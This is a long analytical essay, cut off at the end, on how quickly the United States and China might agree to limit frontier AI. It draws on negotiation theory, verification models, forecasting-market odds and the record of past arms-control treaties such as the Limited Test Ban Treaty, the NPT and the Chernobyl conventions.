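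Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should restrict AI at home first and then ask China to match it. One of his tentative ideas is to require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses now use about half. He thinks this might slow progress by 25–50%, and that it would slow China too because Chinese companies rely so heavily on American ideas. A rule like this could take effect before any negotiation, so it may be the quickest of these ways to slow the race. But it would not bind China, and an American president could drop it as soon as China seemed to be catching up.

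### Two frightened governments can still disagree

Even if both governments wanted to stop developing advanced AI, they would have to agree on how much computing power each could keep during the agreement. Suppose the United States has 80 units and China has 20. If each destroys half, they keep 40 and 10, and the United States keeps its four-to-one advantage. If the United States instead comes down to China's level, they keep 20 each. Both cuts would slow AI a great deal, so a shared fear of AI gives the two governments little reason to prefer one to the other, but the United States would strongly prefer the first and China the second.

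Plan A proposes that the United States give up its lead in algorithms by opening its research, in return for locking in some of its advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo has no strong view on what the final terms should be and leaves the "horse trading" to the negotiators. Mowshowitz takes seriously the objection that China might accept equality but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. In that case, there may be no terms that both countries would sign without large concessions elsewhere.

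The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over a dispute of this sort. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to eliminate atomic weapons. The Americans wanted international control and inspection in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Either order might have led to the goal both professed, but the order affected which side would be stronger in the meantime. They agreed on neither, and the NPT came 22 years later.

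Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that leaders in 1946 did not expect the bomb to kill them whoever built it. Kokotajlo similarly argues that a country can control its nuclear weapons far more reliably than anyone can now control AI. If leaders believed that AI would kill them whoever built it, both sides would fear delay and should be readier to compromise. However, a government that knows its rival is more frightened may hold out for better terms.

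China might also negotiate for reasons other than fear of AI. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously at present, and probably believe that time is on their side. He thinks this could change if they came to fear AI itself, or if they realised they weren't going to catch up and preferred a deal to living under an American superintelligence. A government that negotiated for the second reason would care about relative power from the start of the talks. Kokotajlo also suspects that the United States may be harder to persuade than China, since a country in the lead finds it easier to believe that things are going fine.

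Both governments would also have to remain afraid of advanced AI after signing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered what would happen if both had an algorithm so efficient that either could run a superintelligence in secret. Inspections would no longer help much, so each government would have to be convinced enough of the danger not to run the system, even knowing the other could cheat undetected. That would require much stronger conviction than signing the agreement did.

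### What a quick deal leaves for later

Plan A postpones a lot of the hard bargaining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from 2026, calls the plan "only half of a deal" because it describes in detail how each side would watch the other's computing power and destroy it if the deal collapsed, but includes no procedures for making decisions. The governments would still have to decide, for example, how fast to raise the capability ceiling and what to do if American regulators called a new system safe and Chinese regulators did not.

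Postponement can still be sensible. In May 1942, after months of argument over the Soviet Union's western borders, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty of alliance that left the borders out. The question came back before the war ended and was no easier to settle, but in the meantime the allies had got on with the urgent work of fighting Germany.

The urgent task with AI is to stop dangerous training, so much depends on whether the first deal does that. If companies stop training during the negotiations, a slow negotiation is expensive and frustrating but adds relatively little danger. If leaders announce only that they intend to limit AI, the race continues during the talks, and each side has a reason to get as far ahead as it can before the limits take effect. The Bristol report's one to two years could refer to either kind of deal, but only a deal that stops training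 at the start would make Guest's four years much less worrying. That kind is also harder to get, because leaders would have to give something up on the first day.

A halt would create its own pressures. Stopping all training would freeze America's lead in place, so American negotiators could take their time over the permanent rules, while China would have more reason to press for a restart or train in secret. AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models, which would reduce their losses, but their investors have paid for better ones. The two governments also couldn't check on each other very well at first, because Plan A's monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop. If work on it began only after the deal, two governments that had agreed on little except that they were afraid would have to rely on cruder checks for that long.

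## The case that no binding limit will be agreed in time

Many people who study US-Chinese relations expect the two governments to keep talking about AI without ever limiting it. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, set out their expectations for the summit in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Kevin Allison, saw "no realistic path to an AI agreement" and thought the best possible outcome was a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Two months later, these were still the subject of a Brookings online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

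Some obstacles depend on who holds office and how governments are organised. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment scholar interviewed in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thinks Washington would have to write an industry standard into law and then promote it abroad. But Trump was not interested, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither the United States nor China has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. In China, at least eight organisations, including the army, have a stake in the matter.

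A new president or a frightening incident might remove these obstacles, but two others would probably remain. The countries disagree about who should end up ahead, and checking compliance with an agreement could expose what each most wants to hide.

### Who would end up ahead

Even when two rivals would both gain from a deal, each may hold out for the terms that suit it best. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this observation to the strategist Thomas Schelling and argues that governments must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one.

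The terms of an AI agreement would help decide whether America or China leads in a technology that both consider vital. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. Memories of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left Chinese officials wary of anything that might lock their country into second place. *MAD problem* reports that America's treasury secretary thinks losing in AI would mean "game over".

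Terms that preserve America's lead look like containment to Beijing, while Washington would find it very hard to accept terms that let China catch up. Friedman makes the same argument against Plan A, and adds that inspections can't solve the problem because they show whether each side is keeping to the terms but give neither side a reason to want those terms.

The current dialogue won't settle this either. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants "some constraints" on China and "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers his view and replies that the dialogue "is not a negotiation at all". The two sides would tell each other how they assess and reduce particular risks, without bargaining over limits.

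Still, wanting to be ahead does not by itself rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that even a government that believes in military superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100 points, and each country would lose 10 points to the expense and danger of racing. If both governments think the United States has a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 points to the United States and 20 to China. Any agreement that gives the United States between 60 and 80 points, and China the rest, leaves both better off. China would accept the smaller share because it thinks it would probably lose the race.

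Bargaining can fail when both countries expect to win. If China puts its own chance at 55%, racing is worth 45 points to it, and the two countries together want at least 105 points out of 100. Kokotajlo's impression that Chinese leaders think time is on their side suggests that this case is the realistic one. Fear makes a deal easier by raising the harm each government expects from racing. If each puts that harm at 30 points, they want only 40 and 25, which leaves 35 to bargain over. A trigger event could therefore make a deal possible even if neither side changed its mind about who was winning.

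Neither the United States nor China could deliver its side of the deal all at once, so the agreement would have to last for years while the balance of power kept shifting. If the United States let China catch up, it could not be sure that China would still keep to the terms, and China would have no assurance that the United States wouldn't use its lead to demand more if China accepted second place. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

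Concessions on other matters might persuade a reluctant state to join. In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute in which one group imagined a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. In the group's story, China at first resists, then joins in return for access to the AI chip supply chain. But China is also at least five years behind in that story. A country that is only months behind has more to lose by stopping, so it would presumably ask for larger concessions.

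Some sceptics go further and argue that rivals' goals are opposed. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) makes this argument about nuclear weapons, saying that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. The same argument would have ruled out SALT I, which Washington and Moscow signed even though their goals were opposed throughout the Cold War. An analysis in War on the Rocks likewise finds that arms control is possible when geopolitics are tense. Friedman's narrower version is harder to dismiss. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under a regime that exposed their research and constrained the Party.

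### When checking an agreement helps a spy

Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to an agreement is checking compliance. A state can usually prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it, but what the other side learns may also help it in a war or an arms race. So an agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

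Their mathematical model makes the first condition exact. In each period a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability p, and inspectors detect one that has not yet succeeded with probability d. Trying costs the cheater k, and success gains it G. S is the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

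(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ pG − k

The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because the secret programme succeeds and everyone finds out or because inspectors catch it first. With S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting a programme that has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If the programme has a 20% chance of succeeding, they need at least a 94% chance of detecting it. If inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal too many military secrets, an agreement is possible only in the slower, 10% case. A hidden AI project that could produce a decisive advantage within months would resemble the faster, 20% case.

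Speed alone would not prevent a deal, though. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always agree, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the slower side would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of racing. Agreement becomes difficult when evidence of cheating is in the same place as the inspected state's other secrets.

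Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

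Negotiators can sometimes reduce the inspections a treaty requires. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sites on those terms. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it asked for access to just one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

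These cases make the theory plausible, but they can't show how often this problem, rather than domestic politics, prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to AI. A cluster of thousands of chips is fairly easy to find because it is a large industrial site that draws a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. Some people in China already worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to take the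 country's technical secrets, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian firms own the sites and play no part in national security. American AI companies own or rent their data centres, but Leicht and Singer describe them as central collaborators in national security. The more the armed forces rely on these companies, the more an inspector could learn.

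Better monitoring technology might even make agreement harder. Daley points out that an AI system able to spot a forbidden training run in a set of logs could also infer a laboratory's schedule from them, and that a rival could store the logs and analyse them later with a better system. The inspected state would respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

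In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspections.

Governments could get round the problem for AI in a similar way, by agreeing on something easier to check. They might settle for less than a limit, as in Daley's example, which requires states only to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them. He doubts that a country with a decisive lead would accept even that. Governments might also adopt something harsher. Coe and Vaynman remark that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from telling civilian ones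 from military ones, but at great cost to the economy. Destroying AI chips has the same advantage and drawback. CHARTS falls between these options and is harder to check, because it lets the chips keep running and asks inspectors to find out what they are doing.

### What forecasting platforms show

Several forecasting platforms have hosted questions about agreements of this kind, including Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, and Manifold, where users bet play money. The questions sound alike but describe quite different events.

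In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was a 20% chance that both would be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" before 2030. A companion question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. Later forecasts for both questions appear on *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus community page. A newer Metaculus question covers whether the US and China will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

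Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which runs to the end of 2033, covers the broadest restriction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. An item in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* is about whether the United States and China will both sign an agreement that restricts frontier research because AI might cause human extinction.

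| Platform | Event | Before | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | January 2025 | 19 | 35% |
| Metaculus | The same | 2030 | August–October 2025 | 26 | 26% |
| Metaculus | US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | August–October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| Metaculus | US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
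| Manifold | International moratorium on frontier AGI development | 2034 | March 2026 | 9 | 23% |
| Manifold | Governments sign an agreement restricting research because of extinction risk | 2027 | May 2026 | 11 | 8% |

Only the first two rows of the Metaculus figures describe the same event, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 35% to 9%. The estimated chance of that event fell by about a quarter during 2025, and the estimated chance of a signed treaty before 2040 fell from 71% to 50%. There were only about two dozen forecasters, so a few people joining or changing their minds could account for much of these declines.

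The gap between 26% and 16% concerns ratification, because signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. If the same people had answered both questions, the figures would imply that the two countries had about a 60% chance of ratifying a signed treaty before the deadline.

The 9% forecast is for a different kind of commitment, and its deadline is a year earlier. A treaty that required states to report large training runs would count as monitoring AI development, but it would not limit it. However, "agreement" could cover less formal commitments than "treaty" does. The 9% is the most relevant figure for CHARTS, and it comes from by far the most forecasters.

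Manifold's traders thought a moratorium more likely, even though it is stricter than most limits, but their market allowed five more years. It also doesn't require China to agree, because it resolves to Yes if a US-led coalition adopts a moratorium and credibly threatens to enforce it against countries that refuse. Only nine people had traded, so the 23% deserves little weight.

Manifold's figure for an agreement before 2027 is even less reliable. It was 9% on 7 March 2026, fell to 6% three days later and was back at 8% in May. It is also hard to reconcile with Metaculus's 9% chance of a limit before 2029, because nearly all of that chance would have to fall in the last few months of 2026. Manifold's traders use play money and gain little by correcting the odds of an unlikely event.

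Forecasters think weaker forms of cooperation are more likely. In July 2026, 86 of them gave a 35% chance on Metaculus' question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, which requires at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies to take part. Struct's contract *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* required only a channel for discussing AI safety. It attracted seven traders and $72, and expired in May 2026, four months before the two governments announced such a channel.

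All of these forecasts predate the September and November summits. The summits may have made a limit look more likely, because the two governments are now talking, or less likely, because they met twice without agreeing on one and have less time left before 2029.

### How a 9% chance fits a short negotiation

For a limit to exist before 2029, something must first alarm both governments, they must then negotiate seriously, and they must finish before the deadline. A forecast of 9% covers all three steps together, so it can be this low even if frightened governments could agree within two years.

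Suppose that in June 2026 there was a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment in both countries before 2029, equally likely to come at any point in that period. Suppose also that serious talks would follow in 40% of cases, as Guest estimated. If the talks took about 19 months, the chance of an agreement before 2029 would be 9%. If the chance of a risk awareness moment were only 25%, talks lasting three months would give the same 9%. So someone could expect very fast negotiations and still agree with the Metaculus forecasters.

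The 9% forecast is also compatible with slow negotiations. If the risk awareness moment had already happened by June 2026, Guest's numbers would give about a 5% chance of a signed agreement before 2029. That is close enough to 9% that we can't tell from the forecast whether talks would take one year or four.

Supporters of a short timeline can therefore reply that these forecasts include futures in which nothing frightens either government, where hardly anyone would expect a limit. The Bristol AI Safety Centre report avoided this problem by estimating the time until a risk awareness moment separately from the time needed to negotiate. Forecasting platforms could do the same by asking conditional questions. Metaculus has already asked when AI systems would be able to develop AI software if the United States restricted computing power, and when if it did not. It could also ask how likely a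 US-Chinese limit would be within two years of a major AI disaster.

The reply is right about the numbers, but a trigger would not necessarily remove the other obstacles. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague, thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Emily Otto, another of the fellows in Lewis and colleagues, is more hopeful than Allison and expects either country would "frantically" try to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. But a government can shut down its own systems without an agreement. If it also wanted its rival to stop, it would still have to decide how large a lead to accept and whose inspectors to let in.

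## How fast states have reached agreements after a shock

Guest's averages combine very different kinds of treaties, so individual cases are also useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and 62 governments drafted two conventions on nuclear accidents within four months of Chernobyl. The Chemical Weapons Convention took at least twelve years. But the quick agreements required much less of the states that signed them, and governments had usually done some of the work before the shock.

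### Two agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. That December the Americans submitted a paper to the disarmament committee in Geneva, proposing a direct communications link between capitals for use in emergencies. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

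The United States and the Soviet Union had both thought of a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union called for something similar in July. But each had put the idea inside a plan for general disarmament, which the other was never likely to accept whole. After the crisis, the Americans said the hotline could go ahead separately. Each country only had to keep its own end of the link working and deliver messages promptly, without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors. The White House (1963) fairly called this a "limited but practical step forward".

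The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed almost as quickly, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but governments had been discussing a test ban since May 1955. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had met almost continuously in Geneva from October 1958 to January 1962. They began talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963, had a text ten days later and signed it on 5 August. The treaty entered into force on 10 October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* attributes the speed of the Moscow talks to the earlier "long years of discussion", which had already removed many of the disagreements.

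The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States had suggested a similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The missile crisis made both sides keener on a deal, but it wasn't the only reason Khrushchev changed his mind. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was determined to test its own bomb.

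Even after the missile crisis, the two governments could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, but Khrushchev would not go above three. They also disagreed about how large an area each team could search and who could serve on it. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman think this kind of worry prevents most arms control. In July Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban because, as the Arms Control Association explains, a limited ban would avoid the inspection problem.

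The test ban talks between Kennedy and Khrushchev are probably the best historical evidence against the idea that fear removes the usual obstacles to an agreement. The evidence isn't decisive, because the two leaders were afraid of a war, and a test ban would have made war only slightly less likely. Leaders who feared AI itself would reduce the danger much more by stopping its development, so they might accept inspections of a kind that Khrushchev refused.

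The test ban also offers a rough trial of Plan A's approach, which is to halt first and work out the lasting rules afterwards. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. By early November all three had stopped, and none tested again for almost three years. They came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960, but relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the Americans followed two weeks later. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

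An informal halt began within months and lasted quite a long time, but it ended before the negotiators finished. An AI halt might well be more fragile, because other countries can detect an explosion in the atmosphere much more easily than a secret training run.

### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden pressed for an explanation.

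On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft two conventions in response to the Chernobyl accident, one on giving early warning of accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States adopted the conventions on 26 September, five months after the accident. The warning convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Each could enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to be bound by it.

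The experts could start from guidelines the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984 on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, as Szasz notes in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017). The IAEA also employed people who knew both nuclear engineering and treaty drafting, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

The conventions require very little of governments. Under the first, a state must warn others about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and must tell them when and where it happened and how it is likely to develop. It does not have to close a reactor or let anyone inspect one. Nor does it have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers said they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. A state can also opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. The Soviet Union could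 easily accept these terms, and refusing them would have looked very bad so soon after it had concealed an accident.

An agreement to report dangerous AI incidents would resemble the Chernobyl conventions and might well be reached as quickly, but CHARTS would require much more of states.

### Three treaties with inspectors

No single shock led to the NPT. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously approved a later version in December 1961, according to Kimball's *The NPT at 50* (2018). China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, increased fears that India, Japan and others would follow. But the United States and the Soviet Union made little progress while the United States was considering a NATO nuclear force that might have given West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. That plan faded in 1965, which allowed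 the superpowers to submit draft treaties that August and September, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

The United States and the Soviet Union began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had tentatively agreed on the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the end of the year. Satisfying other governments took another eighteen months. America's allies wanted to know what the treaty would mean for NATO, and several European countries did not want the IAEA to take over from their own regional inspectors. The superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1967 but still had not agreed on the wording about inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* counts seven versions of the joint text before governments began signing on 1 July 1968. The treaty entered into force in March 1970.

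This is weak evidence that the United States and China could reach a bargain on AI in a few months and spend most of their time persuading other countries, because the superpowers were agreeing to keep nuclear weapons away from other states, which suited them both. The states that had to give something up raised most of the objections, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons, never signed. The superpowers were also slow to accept inspectors themselves. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance", to reassure countries that feared a commercial disadvantage. The agreement allowing those inspections entered into force thirteen years later.

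The length of the Chemical Weapons Convention talks depends on when one starts counting. Governments put the subject on the agenda in Geneva in August 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022), John Walker, a former British arms control official, counts about twenty years from the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts twelve years, which roughly matches a start in March 1980, when negotiators set up a working group.

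Talks on a chemical weapons ban intensified after the United States submitted a draft in 1984. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran helped speed them up later in the decade, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, and Walker thinks the end of the Cold War helped too. Negotiators had a text in September 1992, and governments began signing it in January 1993. It took four more years to collect 65 ratifications and prepare the inspectorate.

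Those years produced unusually demanding rules. Inspectors routinely visit civilian chemical plants, and a member can request a short-notice inspection of another member's site. The convention also bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers weapons that nobody had invented in 1992. Its lists of chemicals only determine what inspectors routinely check. An AI treaty could likewise ban dangerous development in general and use a compute threshold only to decide which training runs to inspect. It would then go out of date more slowly, but governments would still have to agree on what counted as dangerous.

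START I, the first treaty to cut the superpowers' long-range nuclear arsenals, had only two parties but still took nine years to negotiate, more than two and a half times the mean that Guest found for bilateral nuclear agreements. It required both governments to destroy weapons they already had and to let the other side's inspectors into their military bases. Talks opened in June 1982, at a time of mass protests against nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union let them lapse at the end of 1983, after the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and they resumed in March 1985. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. Less than five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994.

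### A failure, and a treaty without the great powers

The bombing of Hiroshima shocked the world as much as any new technology has, and governments responded quickly. In November 1945, three months after the bombing, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission to eliminate atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission in June 1946. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under international ownership or control, with intrusive inspections and no great-power veto over punishing violators. On 30 December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

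Of these cases, the Baruch Plan looks most like a strict agreement on AI. It would have restricted a new technology in which one country had a lead, and rivals who distrusted each other would have had to admit inspectors. But only the United States had the bomb then, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop before building one, whereas China already has advanced AI. That might make China more willing to accept a limit, or at least less afraid of being permanently denied the technology.

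The 1997 landmine treaty shows how fast states can give up a weapon when the most reluctant governments stay out. There was no single shock, but campaigners had spent years publicising the deaths and injuries that mines caused among civilians. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada invited governments to return and sign a ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did so in December 1997. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, puts the process at 14 months. Members check on each other mainly through annual reports. The United States joined the final talks but pulled out when the others refused to make an exception for mines in Korea, and Russia and China did not sign either. Going ahead without the most reluctant states would not help much with AI, because the United States and China are the two countries that most need restraining.

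| Case | Shock or spur | Talks began | Signed | In force | Time to signature | Compulsory inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions | Chernobyl, April 1986 | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 and February 1987 | 5 months from the shock | No |
| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | December 1962 (US proposal) | June 1963 | June 1963 | 8 months from the shock | No |
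| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 months from the shock | No |
| Landmine treaty | No single event | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 months from the start of talks | Only if members vote for a mission |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chinese test, October 1964 | August 1965 (first full draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 3 years 8 months from the Chinese test | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons |
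| START I | No single event | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9 years from the start of talks | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Iraqi attacks in the 1980s | March 1980 (working group) | January 1993 | April 1997 | Almost 13 years from the working group | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima, August 1945 | June 1946 | Never | Never | None | Yes |

### Why some were so much faster

The number of parties explains little about how long an agreement takes. Experts from 62 states agreed on the texts of the Chernobyl conventions in under four weeks, while two governments spent nine years negotiating START I. Having more parties did slow the NPT, but mostly because the additional parties were the ones giving something up.

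Proposals made before the shock matter more. Governments had already proposed the main ideas of the hotline and the limited test ban, and the IAEA already had its guidelines. But a proposal can still go unadopted for years if governments dislike its terms. The United States presented its draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention almost nine years before the convention was signed, and the Baruch Plan was detailed but never adopted.

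Who made the proposals also matters. The United States and the Soviet Union had both asked for better communications in 1962, so each already knew the other wanted something similar. The draft AI treaties so far come mostly from researchers, who can solve technical problems in advance but can't show what China or the United States would accept. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before a crisis, with agreed red lines for unacceptable AI risks. These frameworks would help much more if Chinese and US officials helped draft them.

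How fast states reach an agreement also depends on what it requires of them. The hotline and the accident conventions required them to talk to each other, which is easy. The test ban and the landmine treaty required states to give something up, but each left a large gap. The nuclear powers could go on testing underground, and several of the biggest military powers never joined the landmine treaty.

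The fast agreements differ most clearly from the slow ones in whether they required routine inspections. None of the four agreements that took 14 months or less required states to accept them. The three treaties that did took between about three and a half years and more than a decade, and the Baruch Plan, which would have been the most intrusive, failed. Stricter agreements tended to need more inspections, so it is hard to tell whether the strictness or the inspections slowed them down.

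The test ban comes closest to separating them, because the same three governments discussed two versions of it after the same crisis. They could not agree on the version that needed inspectors, but they finished the limited ban, which needed none, in ten days. The limited ban was also less restrictive, though, and the American military, which believed it needed to go on testing, found it much easier to accept. So inspections may have been only part of the problem, though they were the part the negotiators argued about most.

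### Five conditions for a useful warning shot

The Option Space looked at several disasters and crises to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It concludes that one is more likely to do so if five conditions are already in place:

1. An institution exists that has technical expertise and enough standing to bring rival states together.
2. The evidence shows clearly what caused the harm.
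3. The harm crosses borders, so that several countries have a direct stake.
4. Governments' political incentives favour cooperation.
5. Workable technical or political solutions are available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not, because it released little radiation and harmed no other country. The United States reformed its own regulator, and other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty. Covid-19 met some of the conditions, but China and the United States argued about the origin of the virus, and the pandemic treaty that followed the outbreak took more than three years.

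Some of the other cases fit this pattern less well. The Cuban missile crisis did almost no physical harm, yet two agreements followed in under a year, so a shared danger seems to be enough. States also don't always need an established institution. The test ban talks succeeded after the three powers took them out of the large disarmament committee in Geneva, and Canada got its landmine treaty by bypassing the usual UN forums, where reluctant states could block a ban.

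The Baruch Plan failed even though only the fourth condition, political alignment, was missing. Nobody doubted what had destroyed Hiroshima, the danger clearly threatened every country, the UN had set up a commission, and the Americans had a detailed plan. This suggests that political alignment matters far more than the other conditions, but it is also the hardest to use in a forecast. Before July 1963, most observers would have said that the Soviet Union had incentives to oppose a limited test ban. The condition can't predict agreements if we can recognise aligned incentives only after states have agreed.

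The Option Space also has five conditions and only four main case studies, including the ozone agreement, so other sets of conditions might fit the cases equally well. It calls its conclusions "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

For AI, it points out that no body combines the IAEA's technical knowledge with its power to bring governments together. It also predicts disputes over blame. If an AI system crashed a financial market, investigators might not be able to tell whether the model, the company using it or an outside attacker was responsible. Governments could prepare for both problems by creating such an institution and agreeing on how to investigate incidents. Chatham House similarly wants governments to give AI safety and security institutes formal powers to act in a crisis. These measures would make a quick agreement on warnings and assistance more likely.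 They would help less with a limit on development, because the United States and China would still have to agree on which of them would be left in the lead.

### How much depends on the choice of cases

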